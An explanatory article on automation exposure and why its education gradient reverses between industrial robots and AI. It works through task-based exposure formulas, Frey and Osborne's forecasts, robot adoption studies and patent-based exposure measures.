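# Why the education gradient of automation exposure reversed with large language models

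## Exposure, tasks and the education gradient

Automation exposure measures how much of a job a given technology could do or speed up. Economists use it to compare occupations, and the people who hold them, often before the technology's effects on employment or pay are visible. Studies of industrial robots and earlier computers found that workers with less education were the most exposed. Studies of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, write, reason and code, find that exposure rises with education and is highest in desk work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that earlier waves of technology mostly reached middle- and low-skilled occupations, while exposure to AI is concentrated in white-collar ones.

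The two findings are compatible because they concern different technologies. Both use the same arithmetic, in which the sign of the education gradient can reverse without any change in the workforce.

### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

A task is a single piece of work within an occupation, such as "enter data from source documents". An occupation is a bundle of tasks that usually go together in one job. Economists divide jobs into tasks because a new tool rarely takes over a whole job at once. Spreadsheets, for example, took over adding columns of figures, but accountants kept their other tasks.

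Exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of its working time, that a given technology could do or speed up. For LLMs, a task usually counts as sped up if the system could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) applies that threshold and separates exposure from adoption, displacement and wage forecasts. A task can be fully exposed in an office where nobody has bought the software. Exposure is also specific to a technology, so a bricklayer could be highly exposed to a bricklaying robot and hardly at all to a chatbot.

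Most of the data comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, their tasks and the abilities they need. Mouchel and colleagues count 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations in version 30.2. Workers rate the relevance, importance and frequency of each task in surveys, and the programme updates these ratings in batches; the O*NET Resource Center's *What's New?* lists 218 occupations with updates in August 2026. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and finds that 16 of them used O*NET data in some way. Any weakness in the database therefore affects most of the literature. Putka and colleagues note that a list of tasks leaves out conduct that employers value but that belongs to no single task, such as helping coworkers. They expect AI to affect that conduct less, so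 scores based only on tasks may overstate how much of a job AI can take on.

### From task scores to education groups

Two weighted averages lead from tasks to social groups. For an occupation, the researcher multiplies each task's score by that task's weight in the job and adds up the products:

occupation exposure = Σ (weight of task × exposure of task)

For a group of people, the researcher multiplies each occupation's score by the share of the group who work in it, and adds up again:

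group exposure = Σ (share of group in occupation × exposure of occupation)

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, apply this group formula to whole countries. They give each occupation the same score everywhere, but Luxembourg gets 0.37 and Burundi 0.14 because Luxembourg has many people in finance and Burundi has many subsistence farmers. Applying the formula to education groups instead gives the education gradient, which is how exposure changes from less educated to more educated workers. The gradient is positive when exposure rises with education and negative when it falls.

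An invented economy with two occupations illustrates this. Warehouse workers spend 80% of their time on physical tasks and 20% on records. Analysts spend 10% on physical tasks and 90% on records, reports and calculations. A robot can do all the physical tasks, and a language model can do everything else. Warehouse workers make up 70% of school leavers and 10% of graduates, and the rest are analysts.

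| | Robot exposure | Language-model exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Analyst | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| School leavers | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59 | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.41 |
| Graduates | 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17 | 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.83 |

The robot's gradient is negative, from 0.59 down to 0.17, and the language model's is positive, from 0.41 up to 0.83. Nobody changed jobs or went back to school between the two columns. The flip needs only two things: occupations that differ in their mix of tasks, and education groups that differ in their mix of occupations. If school leavers and graduates held the same jobs in the same proportions, every technology would have a gradient of zero. (The two columns mirror each other exactly only because the invented machines divide all the work between them. Real technologies overlap in places, and leave plenty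 of tasks that neither can do.)

The example also shows that the method ignores differences between workers in the same occupation. Every warehouse worker gets 0.20 for language models, whether that person left school at sixteen or has a degree. If graduates tend to do more of an occupation's paperwork, the group averages don't reflect it. An education gradient of this kind therefore reflects only which occupations educated people hold.

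The choice of task weights can substantially change an occupation's exposure score. The best-known LLM ratings, by Eloundou and co-authors, give core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines core tasks as those with a relevance of at least 67% and an average importance of at least 3 out of 5, and classes the rest as supplemental, so neither label measures time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that treatment plans, records and referrals take up only about 16% of massage therapists' working hours, compared with 44% of the occupation under the core-and-supplemental weights. The researchers take each task's frequency from O*NET, ask a language model which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and solve for durations that fit those rankings and fill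 a normal working day. The durations therefore depend partly on a model's judgement, though the researchers also collected data from workers in several occupations as a check.

Time weights lowered measured exposure for most occupations and raised it for the most exposed ones. They also changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, shifting the list from clerical towards analytical roles.

Suppose that record-keeping made up half of the warehouse worker's listed tasks in the invented economy but still took 20% of the time. A researcher who counted tasks would give that occupation a language-model exposure of 0.50. If the analysts' score stayed the same, school leavers would then score 0.62 and graduates 0.86, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.42 to 0.24. Counting tasks can make the education gradient look flatter than it is, because nearly every job has some paperwork on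 its list.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

Before the 2020s, economists had a good rule of thumb for which tasks computers could do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving through city traffic is an everyday activity, but they class it as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules a driver follows. The same was true of reading a scrawled cheque. They borrow the underlying idea, that "we can know more than we can tell", from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

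They cross this distinction with a second one, between manual work and cognitive work (which they divide further into analytic and interactive tasks).

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Calculation, record-keeping, repetitive customer service such as bank telling. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses, selling, managing people. Computers make the workers more productive. |
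| Manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting and picking. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

Educated workers have an advantage in the analysis and persuasion tasks in the top right cell. As computers get cheaper, firms use them in place of people for routine tasks, and cheaper calculation and information make analysis and persuasion more valuable. For example, a better search of past cases improves a lawyer's research. Autor and colleagues estimate that their model can explain 60% of the shift in relative demand towards college-educated labour in the United States between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations, which a fixed score per occupation does not capture.

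The table also suggests that exposure to computers never rose or fell steadily with education. Bookkeepers and bank tellers were exposed, while cleaners and truck drivers, who often had less schooling, mostly were not. This fits *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), which finds that after 1980, occupations in the middle of the income distribution were more exposed to new technology than those at the top or bottom.

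Autor and colleagues based their distinction between routine and non-routine work on the computers of their day, and noted that pattern-recognising software was under development but had played little part so far. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI and jobs* that this distinction no longer sorts jobs well, because current AI learns implicit rules from data and can do cognitive work that nobody ever reduced to a program. Legal writing is the clearest example in the table.

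### Why exposure is not job loss

An exposure of 0.83 is not a forecast that 83% of the work will disappear, for several reasons.

A technology that does a task replaces the labour that used to go into it, but it also frees the worker's time for other tasks and lowers the cost of the product, so customers may buy more. Suppose an audit takes 10 hours and a firm sells 100 audits a month, which takes 1,000 hours. Software then takes over 2 of the 10 hours, so exposure is 20% whatever happens to sales. If sales stay the same, the firm needs 800 hours and has too many auditors. If the lower price brings in 25 more audits a month, it needs 1,000 hours again, and with any more than that it has to hire. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that the outcome for workers depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price and how many tasks the job contains.

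Firms may also create new tasks, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention app developers and drone pilots as jobs that appeared this way. These gains are not guaranteed. They also describe what economists call "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person, so the firm replaces the worker but saves too little to cut prices much or create work elsewhere.

Two occupations with identical exposure could also see opposite changes in pay. In an account by Autor and Thompson that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, the change depends on the skill level of the tasks that remain. Wages tend to rise when a technology removes the easy parts of a job, because the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify. If it removes the expert parts instead, more people can do the job and the wage premium falls.

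Treating exposure as a forecast also assumes that the way people work now will stay the same. Firms often reorganise when they adopt a major technology, and an exposure score is not much use if the task it describes no longer exists.

### Mean exposure and concentration

Some of what the average leaves out can be measured. Hampole and colleagues derive two statistics from a model in which workers divide their time among tasks and software can stand in for labour in each one. Mean exposure is the average exposure of a job's tasks. Concentration is how far that exposure is bunched in a few of them. With w for a task's weight (the weights sum to one) and e for its exposure:

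mean exposure: m = Σ w × e

concentration: C = Σ w × (e − m)²

Two invented jobs, claims clerk and site inspector, each have five equally weighted tasks. The clerk has an exposure of 0.2 on every task. The inspector has an exposure of 1 on report filing and 0 on the other four tasks. Mean exposure is 0.2 for both jobs, but concentration is 0 for the clerk and 0.16 for the inspector.

Both technologies could save about a fifth of the working week, but only the inspector gains by moving the saved time to other tasks. Software has become a slightly better substitute for the clerk in every task, so moving hours from one task to another gains nothing. Software still can't do four of the inspector's five tasks, and those four are worth more than before because the job needs all five and the fifth now takes little time. The inspector spends the freed hours on inspections and so produces more of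 what the employer is short of. In the model, higher mean exposure lowers demand for an occupation as long as firms can swap software for labour within a task more easily than they can swap one occupation's work for another's. Concentrating the same mean exposure in fewer tasks raises demand. The overall change in demand for inspectors depends on which effect is larger, and the model predicts growth only when the improvement is large and concentrated in few tasks.

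Liu and colleagues give real cases close to both extremes. Automatic switching took over nearly everything telephone operators did, and demand for them collapsed. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists handles a small part of their work and leaves them more time for research.

The estimates support the model, at least for AI before the current generation of language models. Hampole and colleagues combined about 58 million LinkedIn profiles with 14 million job postings from publicly traded companies, and worked out which tasks each company's AI applications resembled. To estimate causal effects, they relied on the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for those companies to adopt. An increase of one standard deviation in mean exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm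 by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. By those figures, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on both would still lose share, but only about half as much as it would from higher mean exposure alone. The method compares occupations with one another, so it can't show whether total employment rose or fell.

These results matter for the education gradient because exposure in this data rises with pay, peaking around the 90th percentile, and jobs with high mean exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure (correlation about 0.67). Within firms, employment in occupations near that percentile fell by only about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid, least exposed occupations. When Hampole and colleagues included the faster growth of firms that adopted AI, employment in the highly exposed, high-paid jobs rose slightly relative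 to that group.

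## Forecasts and robot data from before language models

Before language models, economists' evidence about who would lose work to machines came mainly from researchers' forecasts of what machines would soon be able to do and from counts of the industrial robots installed in factories. Both suggested that workers with less education were more at risk. The forecasts did so largely because researchers assumed machines would struggle with writing, design and conversation, an assumption that language models have since proved wrong. In the robot studies, the reason was that robots weld, paint and assemble, and few of the people who did that work had degrees.

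### How 70 labels became 702 forecasts

The best-known forecast is *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2017). They argued that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks no longer separated what machines could do from what they couldn't, because software that learned patterns from large datasets could already handle many parts of driving and of reading handwriting. They therefore assumed that, given enough data, machines could take over almost any task unless one of three engineering bottlenecks stood in the way.

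Perception and manipulation includes recognising objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones and recovering after dropping one. Creative intelligence means coming up with ideas that are new and valuable, and social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people within a decade or two in jobs that depended on any of the three.

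They then needed a score for every occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, read the O*NET task lists, and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in each job if enough data were available. A job got a 1 if the equipment could and a 0 otherwise.

For the bottlenecks they used nine O*NET variables that rate how much of some attribute a job needs. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium one and open-heart surgery is a high one. A classifier then learned from the 70 labelled jobs how the nine ratings relate to the labels. It gives each occupation a number f, which is higher the more the job resembles those labelled 1, and turns it into a probability:

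probability of computerisation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of 2 gives 0.88. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a method that can fit curves and interactions, so dexterity could matter a lot in one kind of job and little in another. They applied it to 702 occupations, which accounted for about 97% of US employment.

To check the method, the researchers trained the classifier on a random half of the labels, predicted the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The classifier ranked a job labelled automatable above one labelled safe about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. That is a good result, but it measures only how consistently the labels follow from the nine variables. If the researchers were consistently wrong about what machines could do, the classifier would reproduce their mistakes and still score well.

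Frey and Osborne classed jobs with an automation probability above 0.7 as high risk, and 47% of US employment fell in that group. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office and administrative support workers, and production workers, along with many service and sales workers such as cashiers and telemarketers. High risk meant that machines could do these jobs "perhaps over the next decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and any new work that might appear.

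The probability of automation was much lower in occupations with higher median wages and larger shares of workers with a bachelor's degree. Frey and Osborne saw this as a break with the recent past, when computers had mostly replaced middle-income work. They expected the next wave of automation to replace low-skill, low-wage jobs.

### Where the negative gradient came from

The averages that Frey and Osborne report for their risk groups show which variables did the sorting.

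| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | Low-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
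| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |

High-risk jobs needed more dexterity than low-risk ones, although dexterity was supposed to protect a job. The creative and social variables did separate the groups in the expected direction, and jobs that score high on originality or persuasion tend to be held by graduates. The negative education gradient therefore followed largely from the judgement that machines would not soon write, design, negotiate or persuade. Without that judgement, only the need for dexterity would protect a job, and the jobs Frey and Osborne had rated safest needed the least manual dexterity, so the same nine variables would imply a positive gradient.

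In their discussion, Frey and Osborne were less sure that educated work was safe than their scores suggest. They thought algorithms trained on large stores of code might eventually write better programs than people do, and they described software that had sorted 570,000 legal documents in two days. But their classifier scored whole jobs on general attributes, so it rated software engineers as low risk. It rated paralegals as high risk and lawyers as low risk, and Frey and Osborne reasoned that cheaper legal research would help lawyers in the medium term.

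### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores for US occupations varied with the tasks that individual workers reported in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, then used those estimates to score individual workers in 21 countries. On average, only 9% of workers passed the 70% threshold. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, fitted a new model using Frey and Osborne's original hand labels and individual answers from the same survey. Across 32 countries, they put 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%.

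Much of the gap between 47% and these figures can come from the 0.7 threshold for high risk, even if estimates of what the technology can do stay the same. For example, if 100 bookkeepers are scored as one occupation and get 0.75, all 100 count as high risk. If they are scored individually, the 40 who only keep books might get 0.90 and the 60 who also advise clients 0.65. The average is still 0.75, but only 40 people are above the threshold.

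Both replies also found that risk fell with education. Arntz and her co-authors expected less qualified workers to bear most of the costs of adjustment. Nedelkoska and Quintini found that risk fell almost steadily as skill level rose, and found no support for the idea that automation was about to reach highly skilled occupations. These findings aren't independent evidence, because both studies built on Frey and Osborne's labels or scores and so carried over the assumption that creative and social work was safe. The dispute was about how many jobs were at risk and hardly addressed which workers held them.

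Frey and Osborne object that the lower estimates count the share of a job's tasks that a machine can do, which assumes that the machine will do the job the way the worker did. Electric street lights made it unnecessary to climb lampposts, and demand for lamplighters collapsed once utilities could switch the lights from substations. This happened without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. A task count would have rated lamplighters and lift operators as safe. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Frey and Osborne's own 2013 forecast. Its labels came from reading task lists, although they tried to allow for ways of simplifying the work.

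### What language models changed

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne's *Generative AI and the Future of Work* reassessed the three bottlenecks. It concluded that language models had removed much of the social bottleneck where people interact through a screen, and part of the creative one, but that the manual one remained.

"The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper, noted that chatbots couldn't pass for human even in plain text, because people have a great deal of common sense that they can't spell out and that a programmer would have to supply. Creativity was hard to automate for a similar reason, since somebody had to state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to encode it. This framing doesn't fit language models, because nobody has to spell out the common sense or what makes an idea valuable. Developers train the models on more text than a person could read in a thousand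 lifetimes, and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers.

Frey and Osborne proposed a rule of thumb that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially automate it. They made two exceptions for educated workers. They expected people to keep managing long-standing relationships that depend on meeting in person, noting that Amazon gives its largest suppliers a human account manager but uses AI to negotiate small contracts. They also thought generative AI would be good at recombining existing styles but poor at conceptual leaps, so it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*.

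Frey and Osborne argued that language models would let average writers and designers undercut better ones. They expected exposure among the most educated workers to affect pay and competition first, rather than simply eliminate jobs. They compared these workers to taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value once every driver had satellite navigation. A study that Frey co-wrote found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered a US city.

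Parts of Frey and Osborne's reappraisal are also out of date. They suspected that language models were close to their limits because training data and money would run short. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, the strongest they discussed, and now prove theorems that had been open for decades. In 2013, Frey and Osborne had cited mathematicians as an example of workers protected by their creativity. In the reappraisal, they also expected automation of physical work to stay mostly in structured or low-stakes settings such as warehouses, but driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic.

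The original forecast predicted two waves of automation with a plateau between them. The first would affect transport, production and office support, and the second, much later, would affect creative and social work. The forecast looks reasonable for office support, since language models affect that work too. Otherwise the order has been close to reversed. Software that can draft a contract or an advertisement spread to hundreds of millions of people while people still drove most lorries.

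### Counting installed robots

Robot studies use data on machines that firms have already bought, so they don't depend on forecasts, but they cover only a narrow class of machine. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose counts most of these studies use, defines an industrial robot as automatically controlled, reprogrammable and multipurpose, which includes welding arms but not cranes or looms. The stock of such robots in the United States and western Europe grew about fourfold between 1993 and 2007. The car industry had 38% of them and electronics another 15%.

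Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, followed industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether those that added more robots changed differently. A simple comparison could mislead, because an industry might buy robots when it is already growing or short of staff. They therefore looked at the work each industry did before robots were common. An industry with many workers in occupations that robots could replace, such as welding or painting, had more reason to buy robots on purely technical grounds.

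In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered output prices. They found no significant fall in total employment, but the share of low-skilled workers (in this literature, usually those with the least schooling) fell. A 2015 version of the paper also reported some evidence that total hours fell for middle-skilled workers, so the losses may have reached beyond the low-skilled.

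The finding about low-skilled workers is less secure than its many citations suggest. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, re-examined the results and found that they depend on comparing industries that use many robots with industries that use hardly any. The effects collapsed when they compared only the heavy users. Controlling for workforce demographics restored the productivity effect, but not the shift against low-skilled workers. Car making and education, for example, differ in many ways besides robots, any of which could have changed who works there.

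Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared places. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and gave each one an exposure to robots. In simplified form:

zone's exposure = Σ (share of zone's jobs in industry × growth in robots per thousand workers in industry)

This is the same kind of weighted average as the group formula for education, with places instead of education groups. If the car industry adds 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a town with 10% of its jobs in car plants scores 2 and a town with 1% scores 0.2. They measured robot growth in European industries that were ahead of American ones in adopting robots, so that a local event such as a strike in Detroit would not drive the measure.

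Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot. Some of these jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, where people spent less once local employment and pay had fallen. Other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods. After accounting for this with a model of trade between zones, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, a loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot.

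Zones with high exposure after 1990 showed no unusual trend in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990, which is good evidence that they were not already declining. The car industry's share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of robots in car making separately from the effect in all other industries. The two estimates were similar, though the one for other industries is less precise.

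The losses fell mainly on routine manual, blue-collar and assembly occupations. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) review the results and describe them as especially negative for low- and mid-skill workers. The American education gradient is therefore negative, but the losses extended well above the least educated workers.

### Workers inside and outside the firms that bought robots

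Dutch administrative records link workers to their employers, so Acemoglu and colleagues could follow individual workers, which studies of industries and towns can't do. They used import records from 2009 to 2020 to identify firms that adopted robots, and found only 218 among about 47,000 industrial firms. These firms were large, though, and employed 6.8% of the workers in the sample.

They expected robots to hurt workers whose tasks the machines take over and to help everyone else in the firm, whose work becomes more valuable as output grows. They defined the affected group in three ways: blue-collar workers in routine jobs, workers in occupations that robots can replace, and workers with at most about ten years of schooling. The table gives the change in hourly wages after a firm adopted robots, first from a comparison across workers and then from following the same workers over time.

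| Definition of affected workers | Affected workers | Other workers | Affected, same people | Others, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar routine | −5.3% | +3.5% | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Replaceable by robots | −5.9% | +3.3% | −1.4% | +1.4% |
| Low education | −6.7% | +5.0% | −1.3% | +1.8% |

Low-education workers lost pay and better-educated workers gained it, which is a negative education gradient. The effects are much smaller when the comparison follows the same people over time, mostly because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots don't do. The low-education group's remaining loss of 1.3% is barely distinguishable from zero. The gap between the two groups is clearer. Within the same firm and year, low-education workers' wages fell by about 3% relative to their colleagues', and their chance of staying employed fell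 by 1.2 percentage points.

Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this may be why they find stronger effects on wages than on jobs. Their data cover too short a period to estimate long-run effects. People who had lost their jobs stayed in the employment estimates for only one year, so the estimates would mostly leave out any lasting damage to them.

The study also covers workers whose own employer bought no robots but whose competitors did. As robot users took a larger share of an industry's sales, the other firms in it shrank. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' adoption cut hours worked at these firms by 6%. Their better-educated and non-routine workers earned more, by about 3% in one estimate, probably because robot users were also trying to hire them. The earnings estimates for routine and low-education workers were negative but imprecise,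 though these workers' earnings clearly fell relative to their colleagues'.

### The dispute over total employment

Most studies of individual firms find that those adopting robots hire more people. Dutch adopters increased hours worked by 4.3%, although labour's share of their income fell by 4.6 percentage points. Losses among competitors help explain why Acemoglu and Restrepo found declines across whole towns. Because Dutch adopters employ only 6.8% of workers, their 4.3% increase adds roughly 0.3% to the total, and a fall of about 0.3% across all other firms would cancel it.

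Findings for whole economies or regions still conflict. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect of robots on total employment across their 17 countries. In their review, Acemoglu and colleagues report that Dauth and co-authors found smaller manufacturing losses in Germany than in the United States, and that growth in other local industries made up for them. They also cite French research in which employment grew even for unskilled production workers, and a Finnish study in which advanced equipment did not harm low-skilled workers. Both measured investment in equipment that included much besides robots, so they are weaker evidence about robots.

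The estimates may differ because German and American labour markets respond differently to the same robots, or because the studies use different methods. The American national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between commuting zones. The evidence is somewhat better on which workers lost out than on how many jobs were lost. The American and Dutch studies agree on the direction of the effect by education, and their methods have little in common, though they share an author.

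### What forecasts and robot counts can show

Acemoglu and Restrepo objected that forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's ignore how other industries and occupations respond to automation, so even a correct forecast can't show the overall effect on employment. A forecast's accuracy also depends on judgements about the next few breakthroughs, and in 2013 a group of machine-learning researchers misjudged which bottleneck would be overcome first. The 47% figure is best read as a record of what well-informed people expected at the time.

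Robot counts record actual installations rather than expectations, but they cover only the places where fixed industrial machines went. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates stop in 2007. Between 2014 and 2020, the number of robots per 10,000 industrial workers rose from 149 to 255 in the US and from 68 to 209 in the Netherlands. Adding more of the same machines would probably continue the same gradient. The counts can't show what happens when robots become able to work in kitchens or hospital wards, so researchers have also turned to patent-based scores and new indices of robot exposure.

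The robot data are even less informative about office work. Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested investment in information technology and found that it had no negative effect on local employment or wages. The forecasts assumed that a degree was good protection against automation, and the robot data did not test that assumption, though an economist in 2015 could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from the two together.

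## What patent texts show about earlier technologies and AI

Forecasts and robot counts are hard to compare with each other, and even harder to compare with studies of AI. If a later study finds that exposure to AI rises with education, the difference from earlier results could come from the technology or just from the method.

Patents make it easier to compare jobs' exposure to different technologies. Each patent describes what its invention does, and American patent texts go back to 1836, so they cover looms, welding robots, accounting software and neural networks. A researcher can use the same method to compare one list of job tasks with robot patents and then with AI patents, so the two scores differ only in the patents used. Patents also describe existing designs, so the researcher has less need to guess what machines will be able to do in ten years.

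### Robots, software and AI on one scale

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, scored occupations' exposure to three technologies by comparing patent titles with descriptions of work tasks. For each technology, Webb used a language-processing program to extract verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from patent titles. The more often a pair appears in a technology's patents, the more inventors are working on that activity. Webb also extracted pairs from O*NET task descriptions, grouped similar words so that "disease" could match "illness", and scored each task by how common its pairs were in the patents. An occupation's exposure combines the scores of its tasks. For AI, Webb drew about 8,000 pairs from a pool of 16,400 patents, according to the Brookings Institution article *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

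Suppose that "predict sales" makes up 0.5% of the pairs in AI patents and never appears in robot patents. An occupation with two equally weighted tasks, forecasting sales and visiting customers, would then score 0.25% for AI (the average of 0.5 and 0) and zero for robots. Raw scores mean little on their own because the sets of patents differ in size and vocabulary, so researchers usually standardise them to show how far each occupation is above or below the average occupation. Standardised scores show which jobs are most exposed to each technology, but not whether AI affects more work than robots do.

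Webb found that robot exposure is concentrated in the bottom half of the wage distribution and software exposure in the middle, while AI exposure peaks near the 90th percentile. William Kerr reproduces Webb's chart of these patterns in a published comment on the study by Liu and colleagues. The AI pattern was new, but the software pattern fits what Autor, Levy and Murnane had found about routine office work.

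Wages are only a proxy for education, but Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019) measures exposure by education level directly, applying Webb's scores to the American workforce. Workers with a bachelor's degree were more than five times as exposed to AI as workers with only a high school diploma. Those with graduate or professional degrees were almost four times as exposed, so exposure dipped a little at the top of the education scale.

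The "five times" figure makes the gap in exposure between graduates and high school workers sound larger than it is. Zero on Brookings' scale is the average job, so the ratio seems to compare distances from that average. If the raw scores were 50 for the average job, 51 for high school workers and 55 for graduates, the graduates would be five times as far above the average, but their raw exposure would be only 8% higher than that of high school workers. The order of the groups is informative, but the size of the ratio isn't. Brookings also warns that the scores are not percentages of tasks that AI can replace.

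Factory workers scored high on exposure, as did educated desk workers, while most low-paid service workers scored low. Men were more exposed than women, partly because many women work in teaching, health support and personal care, where few AI patents applied.

Webb's draft of May 2019 recorded the positive education gradient more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Webb measured exposure to machine learning, which in those years mostly meant software that classified images, predicted numbers or flagged unusual transactions. Language models therefore can't be the whole explanation for the reversal. Much of it seems to go back to the earlier shift from programming rules to learning from examples, which exposed to automation some of the judgement work that graduates do.

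### A 2018 rating that found almost no gradient

Other evidence from the same period is less clear. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, also scored the O*NET occupations for machine learning, but they used people's ratings instead of patent texts. Workers on a crowdsourcing site read descriptions of 2,069 work activities and rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with each of 23 statements about the activity's suitability for machine learning. One criterion was whether the actions and results could be measured well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The researchers averaged the ratings into a suitability score for each activity, and then for each of 964 occupations.

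These scores barely vary with pay. The correlation between an occupation's suitability and its wage percentile was −0.14, so wages account for about 2% of the differences in suitability, and the slope runs very slightly downwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't report results by education. The extremes of their list don't suggest a strong pattern either:

| Lowest suitability | Score | Highest suitability | Score |
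|---|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 2.78 | Concierges | 3.90 |
| Animal scientists | 3.09 | Mechanical drafters | 3.90 |
| Archaeologists | 3.11 | Morticians and funeral directors | 3.89 |
| Public address announcers | 3.13 | Credit authorisers | 3.78 |
| Plasterers | 3.14 | Brokerage clerks | 3.78 |

Archaeologists and animal scientists, who usually need a degree, sit next to plasterers.

This may be partly because the measure barely distinguishes between occupations, half of which score between 3.40 and 3.50 on a five-point scale. Scores for individual tasks vary much more, but most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, so the differences average out. Rater errors would also pull any real correlation towards zero.

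The two methods also measure different things, since the ratings cover what machine learning could do, regardless of demand, and patents reflect what inventors thought worth developing. Automating a highly paid analyst's work is more profitable than automating a concierge's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected a similar pattern in adoption. If managers use the technology where it saves the most money, they will choose suitable tasks with large wage bills, and adoption will not follow the suitability ranking. If inventors followed the same incentive, Webb's positive gradient partly reflects which jobs were most profitable to automate. That doesn't make the gradient wrong, since jobs that inventors target are more likely to change. But the 2018 ratings support only the weaker claim that exposure to machine learning wasn't concentrated in low-paid work, as exposure to robots had been.

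### Robots and AI in Britain

Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024), in *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, repeated the comparison of robots and AI with British data and a newer way of matching texts. They used about 1.3 million patents published between 1980 and 2020 and the official British descriptions of 363 occupations. A language model called BERT turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. This let them measure how close each patent was to each occupation, even when the two texts shared no words. They counted the closest 15% of pairs as matches and measured an occupation's exposure to a technology by its number of matches with that technology's patents.

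Robot exposure was highest among workers who had not finished secondary school and fell steadily with education. AI exposure was lowest in that group and highest among graduates. Workers who had finished secondary school but had no degree were about equally exposed to both. The gradients differ even though both measures use the same job descriptions, workers and matching method. Lábaj and colleagues note that Webb had found much the same for American workers.

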